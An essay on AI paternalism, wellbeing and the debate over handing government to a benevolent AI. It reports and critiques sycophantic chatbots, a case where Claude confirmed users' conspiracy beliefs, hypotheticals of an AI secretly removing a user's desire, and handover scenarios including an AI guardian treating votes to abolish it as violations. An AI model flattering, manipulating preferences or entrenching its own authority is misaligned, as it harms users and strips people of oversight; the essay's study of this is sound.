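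Some nudges work by exploiting bad reasoning. Patients are more willing to have an operation when they hear that 90 per cent of patients survive it than when they hear that 10 per cent die. An AI that picked the first wording to win a patient's agreement would be steering him without giving him a reason. Telling people about a nudge seems to do little to weaken it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default option worked just as well when people knew it was there to influence them.

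Sunstein (2024) argues in *Brave New World?* that AI could tailor such help to the individual. A measure that works on average can still miss the people who need it. Calorie labels, for example, seem to have more effect on people with good self-control than on people without it. Labels can also be unpleasant. In one large sample, the average person would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing graphic warnings on sugary drinks.

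His alternative is a "choice engine", an AI that asks people about their needs and then recommends a product such as a car or a pension. It could correct for present bias, the habit of giving too little weight to the future, by pointing out that a car costing $800 more will save $8,000 in fuel. A moderately paternalistic engine would put obstacles in the way of bad choices, such as extra clicks or asking buyers if they are sure. A highly paternalistic one would block those choices.

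Sunstein wants people to keep a great deal of freedom because they care about different things. In *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (2026), he finds that the welfare case for bans is strongest when most people make the same mistake, and the case for leaving people alone is strongest when they differ, are well informed and are free of bias. An AI that could distinguish between people in these ways would therefore have less need for general bans. It could forbid something to one person and allow it to her neighbour, which no legislature could do well.

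In *Liberal AI* (2026), Sunstein argues that choice engines can respect autonomy and dignity as well as improve welfare. Brendan McCord objects in Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* that a buyer who accepts the engine's choice may get a better car without having weighed anything herself. If she does this with every important decision for ten years, she keeps the right to refuse its advice but may lose the judgement to do so sensibly. The engine also decides which of her preferences are biases. If she wants a sports car that burns a lot of fuel, she may be neglecting the future, or she may just love sports cars. McCord fears that her wants would gradually shift to match the engine's picture of her, while every measure of her welfare improved.

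How far present AI systems weaken people's skills is an empirical question, and McCord's prediction may be too pessimistic, since many people take a doctor's advice for decades and still argue with it. But he is right that facts alone cannot settle what counts as a bias. A well-designed engine could let the buyer state what matters to her before it recommended anything, and then show her which of her preferences it had discounted.

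### A long stay in a pleasant simulation

Suppose Nora, who is 35 and has no children, asks an AI to arrange for her to spend ten years in a simulation. She would live by a warm sea among charming artificial neighbours, remember that none of it is real, and be able to leave whenever she asks. The AI predicts that she will enjoy herself, lose most of her friends and never ask to leave. Nora has heard of Nozick's experience machine and still wants to go.

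| View | Inform or advise her | Make it harder | Forbid it | Remove the desire without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | Yes | Not to deter her | Only if she could never leave | No |
| Soft paternalism | Yes | A pause, to check that she is choosing freely | Not after the check | No |
| Libertarian paternalism | Yes | Only with obstacles she can easily avoid | No | No |
| Paternalism about means | Yes | If the stay would defeat her own aims | If the stay would defeat her own aims | No |
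| Paternalism about ends | Yes | If her aims are mistaken | If her aims are mistaken | Not ruled out |
| Strict Kantian view | Yes, if honest | No | No | No |
| Contractualism | Yes | If people would agree to it in advance | If people would agree to it in advance | Hard to justify |
| Consequentialism | If it does more good than harm | If it does more good than harm | If it does more good than harm | If it does more good than harm |

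The AI should clearly tell Nora about the friends. Mill thought the state could require sellers to label poisons, because any buyer must want to know what he is buying. But once Nora has been told, she may not want a reminder every morning. Mill would also let people press advice on her, as long as she had the final say. But he had in mind advisers she could answer, whereas an AI might know exactly which childhood memory would make her stay. If the AI brought up that memory because it would work, rather than because it was relevant to the decision, it would in effect be deciding for her.

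A soft paternalist could accept a month's wait because it would show whether Nora's wish outlasts a bad winter. A heavy fee would be different. Mill argued that taxing alcohol purely to make it harder to get differs only in degree from banning it. A better safeguard might be to limit each stay to a year and let Nora renew it from outside, so that she could reconsider. Mill cites Wilhelm von Humboldt's similar view that contracts for personal services should never bind anyone beyond a limited time.

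If the simulation had no exit, Mill's argument against voluntary slavery would support forbidding Nora to enter. If she had a small daughter, the AI could stop her for the daughter's sake, which would not be paternalism. Neither is the case, so justifying a ban requires claiming that Nora is wrong about what is worth wanting or about what will serve her aims. A consequentialist AI's answer would depend on its theory of wellbeing. A hedonist one might urge her to enter, so permission to interfere for her own good could just as easily be used to push her in.

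The AI could also remove Nora's desire to go, by putting a drug in her water or by spending months arranging her days so that ordinary life looked more attractive. Friends do something similar when they invite a lonely person to dinner, but she can see what they are doing, and they want her company. If Nora asked the AI to remove the desire, as a smoker might ask for a pill against cravings, it would not be paternalism because she had consented. Doing it without asking seems worse than forbidding the trip, because if she were forbidden to go, she would still know what she wanted and could protest. After the drug, she would have nothing to protest and might thank the AI, but her thanks would be poor evidence that it had treated her well.

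### Wants that an AI has shaped

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story to describe adaptive preferences, which are wants that people adjust to match what they can get. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, for Elster, people do this unconsciously to escape the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, which discusses young people who had rejected higher education, says that Sen and Nussbaum are more concerned with people who have learned to deny themselves. A girl who says university isn't for her may know what she wants, or she may have ruled it out because nobody she knew had gone.

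*In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many of the preferences people form by adapting to their circumstances are fully rational, and that the test is how the person herself appraises them. A runner who loses a leg and takes up singing may be glad, on reflection, to be a singer, even if her circumstances led her to it.

The foreword to Elster's *Sour Grapes* argues that if people's wants could adapt without limit, any policy would satisfy them, so the aim of satisfying wants would give no guidance. Suppose a hundred people want to attend a concert in a hall with sixty seats. An AI could add forty seats, or it could make forty people lose interest in music. Everyone who still wanted a seat would get one either way, so an AI judged only by the share of wants it satisfied would score the same for both, and the second might be cheaper.

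Judging the AI by what people originally wanted would rule out the second method, but it would also give the AI no credit for teaching a bored boy to love the cello. Judging it by what they want afterward would credit it with both the boy's new love of music and the forty concertgoers' loss of interest. A more promising test is whether people would accept the change if they knew how it came about. The boy probably would, and the concertgoers probably would not. But this test also fails if the AI has shaped the standards people use to judge the change.

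The AI could not solve the problem by deciding never to influence anyone. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that most AI systems used with people will change those people's preferences, whether or not the designers intend it, and that ignoring the change does not prevent harm. Nora's simulation would change what she wants, and so would ten years in a big city. But an AI could at least avoid changing what people want merely to make its own task easier, and let others check whether it had done so.

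### *Brave New World*

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) depicts a government that shapes people's wants from the beginning of their lives. The World State grows people in bottles, prepares each for a caste, and plays them slogans while they sleep. Adults have secure jobs, plenty of entertainment and sex, and a drug called soma for any remaining unhappiness. Mustapha Mond, one of the rulers, says that people get what they want and never want what they can't have.

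Mond cares mainly about stability, so much of what his government does fails Dworkin's third condition, that the interference be meant for the person's own good. If an AI ran the same system purely for people's good, the first condition, that it interfere with their liberty or autonomy, would still be hard to apply. A worker bred to enjoy operating a lift has never had another plan for the AI to thwart, and nobody can ask an embryo for consent. Dworkin's definition works best for people who already have wants of their own.

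A hedonist would have little to object to in the World State apart from the misery of a few characters, and much the same is true of a simple desire theorist. Asking the citizens to judge their own desires would not help, because the state taught them the standards they would use while they slept. Mill's second argument offers a clearer objection, which is that the state prevents most people from developing the judgement to choose how to live.

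Parents give children wants that the children did not choose, and Mill accepted that society has absolute power over people while they are young. But a good upbringing prepares children for adulthood and enables them to question later how they were raised. McCord quotes Alexis de Tocqueville's description of a mild, watchful power that would resemble a parent's if it prepared people for adulthood, but that keeps them in childhood instead.

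Huxley makes the World State easy to condemn by having it stunt the lower castes before birth. A kinder version could make everyone healthy, clever and equal, but teach them to find Shakespeare ridiculous and solitude unbearable. Objecting that these people are missing great goods requires a view about which goods are great. A more modest objection is that they cannot find out whether they are missing anything. Mond sends misfits to islands where they can live with other unusual people, but even a right to leave would do little to protect most citizens, because the state has taught them not to want to go.

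### An AI that only obeys

An AI could avoid most of these dangers by doing whatever its user asked, but it might then fail to protect people from their own impulses. Suppose a man who gambles asks an AI to help him save for a house, then at two the next morning tells it to move the savings to a casino. A purely obedient AI would follow both instructions, and he might lose his deposit within hours.

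Laukkonen and colleagues say that people often prefer flattery to truth and quick answers to understanding, so an AI trained to please them may leave them worse off. They also deny that ordinary limits on an AI's obedience are neutral. Few people object when an AI refuses to help with bombs, but developers may allow it to help run a factory farm more efficiently, which is also a moral choice even if nobody describes it as one.

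Mill still wanted people to point out each other's faults more freely than good manners allowed. An AI that transferred the gambler's money without comment would do less than Mill asked of a friend.

### Positive alignment

Laukkonen and colleagues call most existing work on AI safety "negative alignment" because it concentrates on preventing harm. They compare it to twentieth-century psychology, when psychologists learned much about mental illness but could not tell from that alone what a good life was. They want a second programme, positive alignment, to develop AI that remains safe and cooperative while actively supporting human and ecological flourishing. Such AI would allow for different ideas of a good life, adapt to its context, let users set its aims, and answer to many authorities.

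One model for such an AI is a good doctor or lawyer. Clients pay for superior knowledge and judgement, not just to have their instructions carried out, but they make the final decision. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance", in which a person authorises an AI to help her act in line with her deeper goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals for her. People who want a system that only follows instructions should be able to have one. An AI should also show its uncertainty and explain trade-offs, since people may treat a system that always sounds certain as an authority.

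Consent makes a difference in the gambler's case. If he asks in advance for a day's delay on any transfer to a casino, the AI can refuse him at two in the morning on his own instructions. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly suggest training models to resist short-term wishes that conflict with a user's stated long-term goals. But he might say then that he no longer wants a house, and the AI would have to judge whether he had changed his mind or merely had a craving. A day's delay handles this fairly well, because he can confirm the new plan the next afternoon. A lock he could never undo would be uncomfortably close to the contract Mill thought no law should enforce.

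The paper also opposes giving one institution the power to define flourishing. Developers would train general models, and communities would then adapt them to their own values. A parent might buy a set of values for homeschooling from an educational charity, and an online community might set rules for the AI agents that operate there. Citizens' assemblies could help groups state their values and clarify their disagreements. Independent auditors could check whether a model's behavior matched its advertised values. Groups would be free to copy a system, change it and leave.

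Some AI companies have begun asking the public how their models should behave. The Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic asked a representative group of about a thousand people to help draft principles for a model. The resulting model showed less bias on several social measures and did no worse on standard tests. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed parts of its guidelines in response, but it kept the final decision and rejected some proposals as too risky.

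Laukkonen and colleagues go too far when they write that any centralised attempt to define the good life "inevitably collapses into paternalism or authoritarianism". A national health service has to decide which conditions are worth treating, and it can do so without controlling how people live. Having many authorities instead of one doesn't guarantee more freedom either. Mill feared the disapproval of neighbours as well as the law, and a village can restrict its members more than a state does. When a parent chooses the values of a child's AI tutor, only the parent has consented.

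The paper leaves several questions open, including some it raises in a short section on liberty and paternalism. When may an AI resist a user's request for the sake of her longer-term flourishing, and what should it do if its view of her good is the opposite of her own? Who has the standing to define flourishing, and by what procedure? What would count as success for an AI that promotes flourishing, and who is responsible if it fails or regularly serves some groups worse than others? Laukkonen and colleagues accept that these questions have no purely technical answers.

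The first is hardest when the person has given no earlier instruction. Suppose the gambler has a sister who is drinking herself to death. She has never asked for help, she understands what her doctor has told her, and every evening she asks the AI to order another bottle. Mill would have the AI warn her and then place the order, unless she was no longer in a state to think. A hard paternalist would have it refuse. Consented guidance does not settle the case, because she has not consented to any guidance.

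## How do today's AI systems affect wellbeing and independence?

Many people talk to chatbots about their quarrels, worries and loneliness, and researchers have begun to measure the effects. The main trials lasted three or four weeks and used a model that OpenAI has since replaced, so the results are better evidence of how people respond to certain kinds of AI behaviour than of how any current product affects them.

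### Four weeks of daily conversations

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three formats (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with three types of conversation. Some people could discuss anything, some received a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and some received an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with family and friends, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life.

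On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but socialised slightly less. These changes are weak evidence of chatbots' effects, because every group used a chatbot. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the change of season could have caused both.

The differences between groups were small too. For the same amount of daily use, people who talked by voice ended the trial a little less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. But the engaging voice led people to talk for longer, an average of 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, so comparing people with equal use leaves out part of its effect. The advantage of voice disappeared among heavy users, and heavy users with the neutral voice socialised less than heavy users who typed. People given personal topics ended the trial slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who could talk about anything.

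People who used the chatbot most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the trial, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But participants chose how long to talk, and a bad month may make someone both feel lonely and talk to a chatbot more. Average use was about five minutes a day and the maximum was 28, so the trial can't show how spending every evening with an artificial companion affects someone.

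Evidence about such people is thinner. Ruan and colleagues found little research that estimates the effect of using chatbots compared with not using them, and they say some work on chatbots for people with mental health troubles has the same gap. They cite a warning that heavily dependent users may experience an update to their companion as the loss of a loved one. A benevolent AI could avoid this by not changing people's companions. They also describe a danger that would be harder to avoid: a person who spends less time with other people may become worse at getting on with them. A questionnaire about loneliness would not detect this while the companion kept the person content.

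### Why people prefer flattery

A chatbot is sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear, whether or not that is true or good for them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how often 11 leading models explicitly approved of what a user had done. In one test, they used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. Reddit voters are not a moral authority, and because the test included only posts where they had faulted the writer, any disagreement with them had to favour the writer. On general requests for advice, which the researchers had not selected this way, the models still approved of users' actions 47 per cent more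 often than human advisers did.

Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that took their side less readily. Those who used the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the model's answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Such a model can make people feel vindicated at some risk to friendships they also want to keep. The researchers measured intentions, though, and did not follow up to see who apologised.

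The harm from sycophantic AI may come partly from not being challenged rather than from being praised. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking a side. In a test with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make users blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one did.

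Longer use had a different effect. The same researchers gave 1,364 Americans a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood, and felt better after each conversation, than those with the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their interactions with real people (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70), although they spent just as much time with others.

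Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. Users of the neutral chatbot felt that people understood them better than the chatbot did, by 0.56 points. Among users of the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.13. The effect is small, and the researchers had planned satisfaction as an exploratory measure. They found no difference in overall mood. Ruan and colleagues point out that the main results compare one chatbot with another, so they are evidence against flattery, not against chatbots in general.

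Letting people choose may not help. In another of the studies, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than others to say its advice was the most useful. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that developers will probably have to change the models themselves. That would take away something most users preferred, so developers need a better justification than a small average effect, or should at least try warning people first. The participants chose after three exchanges with each chatbot, without being told about the likely effect on their friendships. The researchers have not yet tested whether a warning would change their minds.

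### Handing over judgment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looks for more serious cases in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The paper counts people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly rated each conversation's potential to have these effects. To protect privacy, they had Claude models read and rate the conversations.

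Some users asked Claude what to say to a romantic interest and received complete messages with emojis, along with instructions such as waiting three or four hours before replying. They sent these messages and came back for the next one. Others asked Claude whether a partner was manipulative and accepted its judgment. In a smaller group, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives and intelligence agencies were conspiring against them.

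The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, or about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software. Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's in over 95 per cent of test cases, but the scale has only four levels, so many conversations rated moderate could be mild. Asking for help with a message can also be harmless. A shy man may find that Claude's draft expresses exactly what he meant, and Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone is not in itself disempowering.

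Evidence of actual harm was rarer. Users had apparently adopted a false belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some users who had sent messages that Claude wrote said afterwards that "it wasn't me". The true figures are probably higher, because people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot.

More troublingly, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval was well below average when users had acted on Claude's words and regretted it, but above average when they had come to believe something false. Users therefore rewarded some of the mistakes they didn't notice.

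Among conversations that users rated, the share with at least moderate potential to disempower the user rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, but the models may have changed, or people may have become more willing to confide in them.

### Losing skills

People who depend on AI can also lose abilities, but some losses matter little. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a traveller who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS. They would count the lost skill as disempowering only if she needed it to understand the world, to judge what matters to her or to act on that judgement. Their criterion leaves out the satisfaction of mastery, which a sailor who loved steering by the stars would lose if she forgot how. Self-determination theory treats that satisfaction as a basic psychological need.

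Today's models seem poorly designed to protect users' skills. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models and had a language model check each for helpful or harmful behaviour. The models did worst at supporting learning and skill. They showed the desired behaviours in 45.9 per cent of those tests, compared with 68.7 per cent overall, and avoided the undesirable ones in 16.3 per cent, compared with 53.1 per cent overall. Human experts agreed with the automated checks in 83.3 per cent of the cases they reviewed.

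The learners in these conversations were simulated, so the conversations can't show whether using an assistant builds or erodes people's skills. To find that out, researchers have to test what people can do alone after using one. The effect may differ between a student who lets the assistant write her essays and one who has it criticise her drafts.

### What developers tell their models

AI developers have written rules to limit flattery and unhealthy reliance. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as to immediate wishes. It allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, so Claude can write code for someone who doesn't want to learn programming. OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, says the company's models should not flatter users or always agree with them.

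Such rules work only as well as the training behind them. Sharma and colleagues explain that developers use these documents to generate training examples, but that human ratings remain central, and most ratings capture what people like at the time. They tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people would favour and is used to steer training. Anthropic had trained this one to value helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers, picking the answers it scored highest did not much change how often disempowering answers appeared. Some other part of training would therefore have to make an AI system follow a rule about long-term flourishing.

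Developers can change a model's behaviour when they agree on what counts as harm. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations between people in mental health crises and 77 versions of models released since May 2024. Newer models responded much better to users who were obviously in crisis, including people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. They still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as a request for fiction or role play about suicide. The request might come from a novelist or from someone in danger, and a model can't determine which from a rule to protect wellbeing.

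### Turning flourishing into a score

A developer who wants models to promote flourishing needs a way to tell whether they do. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, which Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, is one attempt. It comes from Gloo, a technology company that works with churches and other faith organisations. It uses the six domains of the Global Flourishing Study and adds faith and spirituality, although VanderWeele regards religious community as a path to flourishing and not as a component of it. The grading has four steps:

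1. The model answers 1,229 questions. More than three-quarters have fixed answers, many of them from exams in subjects such as anatomy, philosophy and personal finance.
2. On open questions, a second language model plays an expert, such as a financial professional, and answers yes or no to items such as whether the advice is actionable. A weighted total becomes a score from 0 to 100.
3. Judges for other dimensions score the answer too if they find it relevant. Advice on retirement savings that suggests talking to one's family also earns a score for relationships.
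4. The three resulting scores in each dimension combine into one by a geometric mean, and so do the seven dimensions. To take the geometric mean of seven scores, one multiplies them together and finds the seventh root.

The first round tested 28 models, and OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 72. Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative Insights Report* (2026) covers 36 models, the best of which scored 83 or 84 in June. No model has reached 90, the target that Hilliard and colleagues set and call somewhat arbitrary.

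The overall score is a geometric mean, chosen so that strength in one dimension could not hide weakness in another. A zero in any dimension makes the total zero, but a less extreme weakness can lower the total only slightly more than it would in an ordinary average. The o3 model scored 87, 79, 43, 88, 68, 66 and 83, with the 43 for faith. The ordinary average of these scores is 73, only a point or two above the geometric mean, and a model with 72 in every dimension would have had the same overall score as o3. If o3 gained seven points on faith, it could lose nearly twelve on health without changing the total.

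This happened on a larger scale with GPT-5.1. Its accuracy on the fixed-answer character questions, which are about moral scenarios, fell from 83 per cent in December 2025 to 37 per cent in June, but Gloo reports that its overall score fell only from 83 to 79. Under the original formula, a fall of that size in one component would by itself lower a score of 83 to about 80.

The judges' ability to recognise good advice is also doubtful. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models in the first round, got 23 per cent of the fixed-answer health questions right, about what guessing would achieve. The judge still gave the model's health advice 88 out of 100, close to the 92 it gave o3, which got 78 per cent of the same questions right. The scores seem to reflect a supportive manner more than medical knowledge. Judgements can also change over time. Gloo kept the same two OpenAI models as judges, but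 between December and June they began to treat many more of one model's answers as relevant to faith, and Gloo does not know why.

The scores also depend on whose idea of flourishing the judge applies. Gloo runs a second version of the test based on a Christian worldview, and every model scored lower on it, with none above 78. The average for faith was 50. One open model, GPT OSS 120B, was among the leaders on the general version but eight points behind them on the Christian one. Gloo sees these results as evidence that models default to secular answers. A Christian user may well want different answers, but there is good reason for a model not to assume a user's beliefs when nothing indicates what they are.

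No version of the test measures what people do after getting an answer, so advice to call a sister gets the same score whether or not anyone calls her. ImpactBench uses conversations of several turns, which are more realistic, but its users are simulated and its rankings change with the weight given to each measure.

### Return on Flourishing

Ruan and colleagues propose measuring what happens to people instead. They would combine surveys with records such as sickness absence, membership of community groups and air quality, and group them into physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. A weighted sum of the six gives a flourishing score, F. The Return on Flourishing of a policy or an AI system is then

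change in F ÷ resources invested

where the change is measured against what would have happened otherwise.

Suppose the six dimensions have equal weight, and an AI scheme raises a town's financial score by 30 points, lowers its relational score by 12 and leaves the other four unchanged. F rises by 3 points (18 ÷ 6), so the return is positive even though people's relationships have suffered. Before approving the scheme, Ruan and colleagues would also require that no important dimension falls below an agreed floor, that no group suffers an unacceptable loss, that the result holds under other reasonable weights, and that no feasible alternative does better. In their own example, a company uses AI to raise output by 15 per cent and cut errors by 12 per cent, but its workers lose autonomy, security and meaning, so the company would have to redesign the scheme before extending it.

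Floors protect better than a geometric mean because they can stop a scheme well before any score reaches zero. Ruan and colleagues leave the choice of floors and weights to public deliberation, which still has to combine people's conflicting values. Dividing by cost is also questionable in a very rich society. A scheme that adds one point for $1 million has twice the return per dollar of one that adds ten points for $20 million, but such a society might sensibly prefer the second.

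The indicators can also mislead. As Ruan and colleagues acknowledge, sickness absence may rise because people are ill or because they can finally afford to stay at home. The paper also suggests tracking divorce rates, which an AI could lower by making divorce harder. That risk would grow if an AI had F as its goal, as Ruan and colleagues eventually hope. They say that nobody has validated the framework in a field trial and that it is not ready to serve as an AI's reward function.

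### From a chatbot to a society

Unlike people in a society managed by AI, participants in the trials did not rely on ChatGPT for housing or hospital care, and they could all close the app. Chatbot companies may also gain from keeping people talking, a motive that a benevolent AI would lack. Such an AI could follow people for decades instead of weeks, and might notice a slow loss of friendships that no present study could detect.

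The evidence about feedback applies more directly, because even a benevolent AI would have to learn what is good for people partly from what they say and choose. In these studies, people preferred the chatbot that left them less satisfied with their friends, and gave high ratings to conversations that had misled them. An AI that judged its schools or clinics by how pleased people were on the day could make similar mistakes, with far more serious consequences. Asking again a year later would be better, but people would not report false beliefs they still held.

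Like the trials of guaranteed income, these trials can't show what happens when everyone takes part. If everyone else had a patient and flattering AI companion, a woman who never used one could still be worse off, because her friends might come to find her tiring by comparison.

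## Would people flourish if a benevolent AI governed them?

In autumn 2026, people in and around the AI industry argued publicly about handover, their term for giving AI lasting authority over the direction of society. Much of the argument was about whether anyone could build an AI worth trusting with that power. Even if someone could, people might never be able to remove it the way they can close a chatbot, and they would still have to ask whether they could live well under such a ruler, however good it was.

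### The case for handover

Scott Alexander defended the idea of rule by a benevolent AI in *Against Against Handover* (October 2026). According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Alexander separates two views that critics tend to lump together. Successionists think AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even if human interests suffer. Handoverists put human interests first but think that AIs in control might serve those interests best. Almost everyone in AI safety rejects the successionist view, and Alexander finds the handoverist view plausible.

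Letting an AI govern sounds less strange if one thinks of the state as a service provider. It supplies clean water, pensions and courts, and most people care more about how well these work than about who runs them. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that supporters compare the handover to self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive far less, if at all. If AI could also cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, supporters think refusing it control would be irrational, or even unethical.

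Comparing an AI government to a self-driving car works where people agree on the aim. Passengers all want to arrive alive, so accident figures can show whether the AI or a human drives better, and people could judge an AI that ran flood defences in much the same way. But governments also choose between aims, such as whether a valley should become a nature reserve or a shrine, and performance figures can't settle those choices. An AI could do all the administration and leave such questions to voters, so better services are not a reason to let it choose society's direction.

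Alexander describes five versions of handover, which Parekh lists as "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". "Kemalist" refers to Kemal Atatürk, who founded the Turkish republic. The Turkish army later saw itself as the guardian of his secular principles and repeatedly forced elected governments from office. "Night Watchman" refers to the minimal state, which only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. The table shows how much people would still decide if each AI worked like the institution it is named after. These details come from the institutions, not from Alexander's essay.

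| Version | What the AI would do | What people would still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | Step in when elected leaders break basic rules | Their leaders and nearly all their laws |
| President Claude | Run the government from day to day | Laws and budgets, and perhaps who is president next |
| Parliament of Angels | Debate and pass laws, as an assembly of several AIs | Perhaps which AIs sit in the assembly, or whose values each represents |
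| Night Watchman | Prevent violence, theft and fraud | Everything else, including which communities to form |
| God | Arrange the world as it sees fit | Whatever the AI leaves to them |

An AI with fewer powers can be harder to remove than one with more. An AI president that ran every ministry could still lose an election at the end of a fixed term. An AI guardian that only policed leaders, but judged for itself when they had broken the rules, could treat a vote to abolish it as a violation.

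Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, thinks that Alexander prefers the last version. Alexander writes that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would let it choose its own direction and humanity's, with the prompt "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo doubts that people could ever be sure enough of the AI's benevolence. Even if they could, the prompt doesn't settle how they would live, because a benevolent AI might decide that people should govern themselves, and return its power to them. They would then govern themselves because the AI had decided to let them.

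### Consent

Teslo, who had moved to San Francisco three weeks before she published her reply, quotes a man at a large AI lab who expects an AI to rule humanity permanently. He told her he did not prefer this outcome but could see no other once superintelligence existed, and that it was much better than everyone dying. She estimates that some version of handoverism is held by 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the labs, and by a higher share of people in core roles inside the labs. Her estimate is an impression from conversations, not a survey, and it seems to include people who are resigned to handover as well as those who want it.

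Her main complaint is that even the optimists leave so much out. They rarely say in detail what handover would look like, what democracy would mean afterwards, or how most of humanity would come to consent. They also take the end of human labour almost for granted and don't satisfactorily explain how people would remain useful to one another. People could still be useful to friends and relatives who wanted help from them in particular, but it is harder to explain how most of humanity would come to consent.

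Suppose the whole world voted on whether to hand government permanently to an AI, and 70 per cent agreed. The other 30 per cent could not campaign to reverse the result, as they could after an ordinary election. Dissatisfied members of Nozick's communities can leave, but these people would have nowhere to go because the AI would govern everywhere. Their grandchildren would live under the decision without having had a vote. Mill's argument against voluntary slavery applies with more force to this vote, because each person voting for the handover would give up other people's later choices as well as their own.

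A supporter could reply that nobody alive consented to their country's constitution either. That is true, but the citizens of a democracy can usually amend theirs. A benevolent AI could answer much of the objection by letting each generation vote again on its rule, but its authority would then last only as long as people renewed it.

It is hard to say how people would vote. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, calls handover extremely unpopular with the general public, which seems likely. But the polls that journalists cited during the dispute were about other things. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, mentions a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57 per cent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community. Someone could oppose a data centre because of their electricity bill and still want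 an AI to run the tax office.

### Permanent losers

Jack Despain Zhou's objection in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026) is more basic and would apply even if everybody had voted. He argues that no person or group has a single will. Each is a coalition of wills competing for control, often productively. He therefore denies that anyone has a coherent extrapolated volition for an AI to carry out. No negotiation can let every will win, so "a permanent peace means permanent losers", and he thinks the losers are right to reject their disempowerment.

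A woman may want to be both a devoted mother and a serious painter. Over twenty years she gives more time to one and then to the other, and she never settles which matters more. If an AI arranged her life to suit her "real" wishes, it would have to choose a balance for her, and part of her would object to any balance it chose. Similarly, a party that loses an election this year may win in four years, which gives it a reason to keep arguing instead of taking up arms. If an AI settled political disputes for good, the losers would no longer have that reason.

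Zhou goes too far when he says that permanent losers are right to resist. Slave owners lost permanently when slavery ended, and they had no good reason to reject the outcome. His point is much stronger when both sides have a decent claim, as in most of the conflicts Berlin described. Even then, an AI wouldn't have to favour the same side for ever. It could give a valley to farmers for one generation and to hikers for the next. Neither group would lose the valley permanently, but both would have lost the power to get the decision changed.

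Zhou also worries that AI is making people more alike. He sees Claude's style in conference slides, videos and the articles people send him, and thinks many voices are merging into one. This is one editor's impression, and he also mentions artists who have used language models to make original work. He found, too, that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 could often identify him as the author of essays he had never published, so an individual voice can still be very distinct. But he points out that if everyone consulted the same wise adviser before writing, voting or choosing a school, they might grow more alike even if the adviser never forbade anything, and a constitution would not prevent this.

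### Is there a stable alternative?

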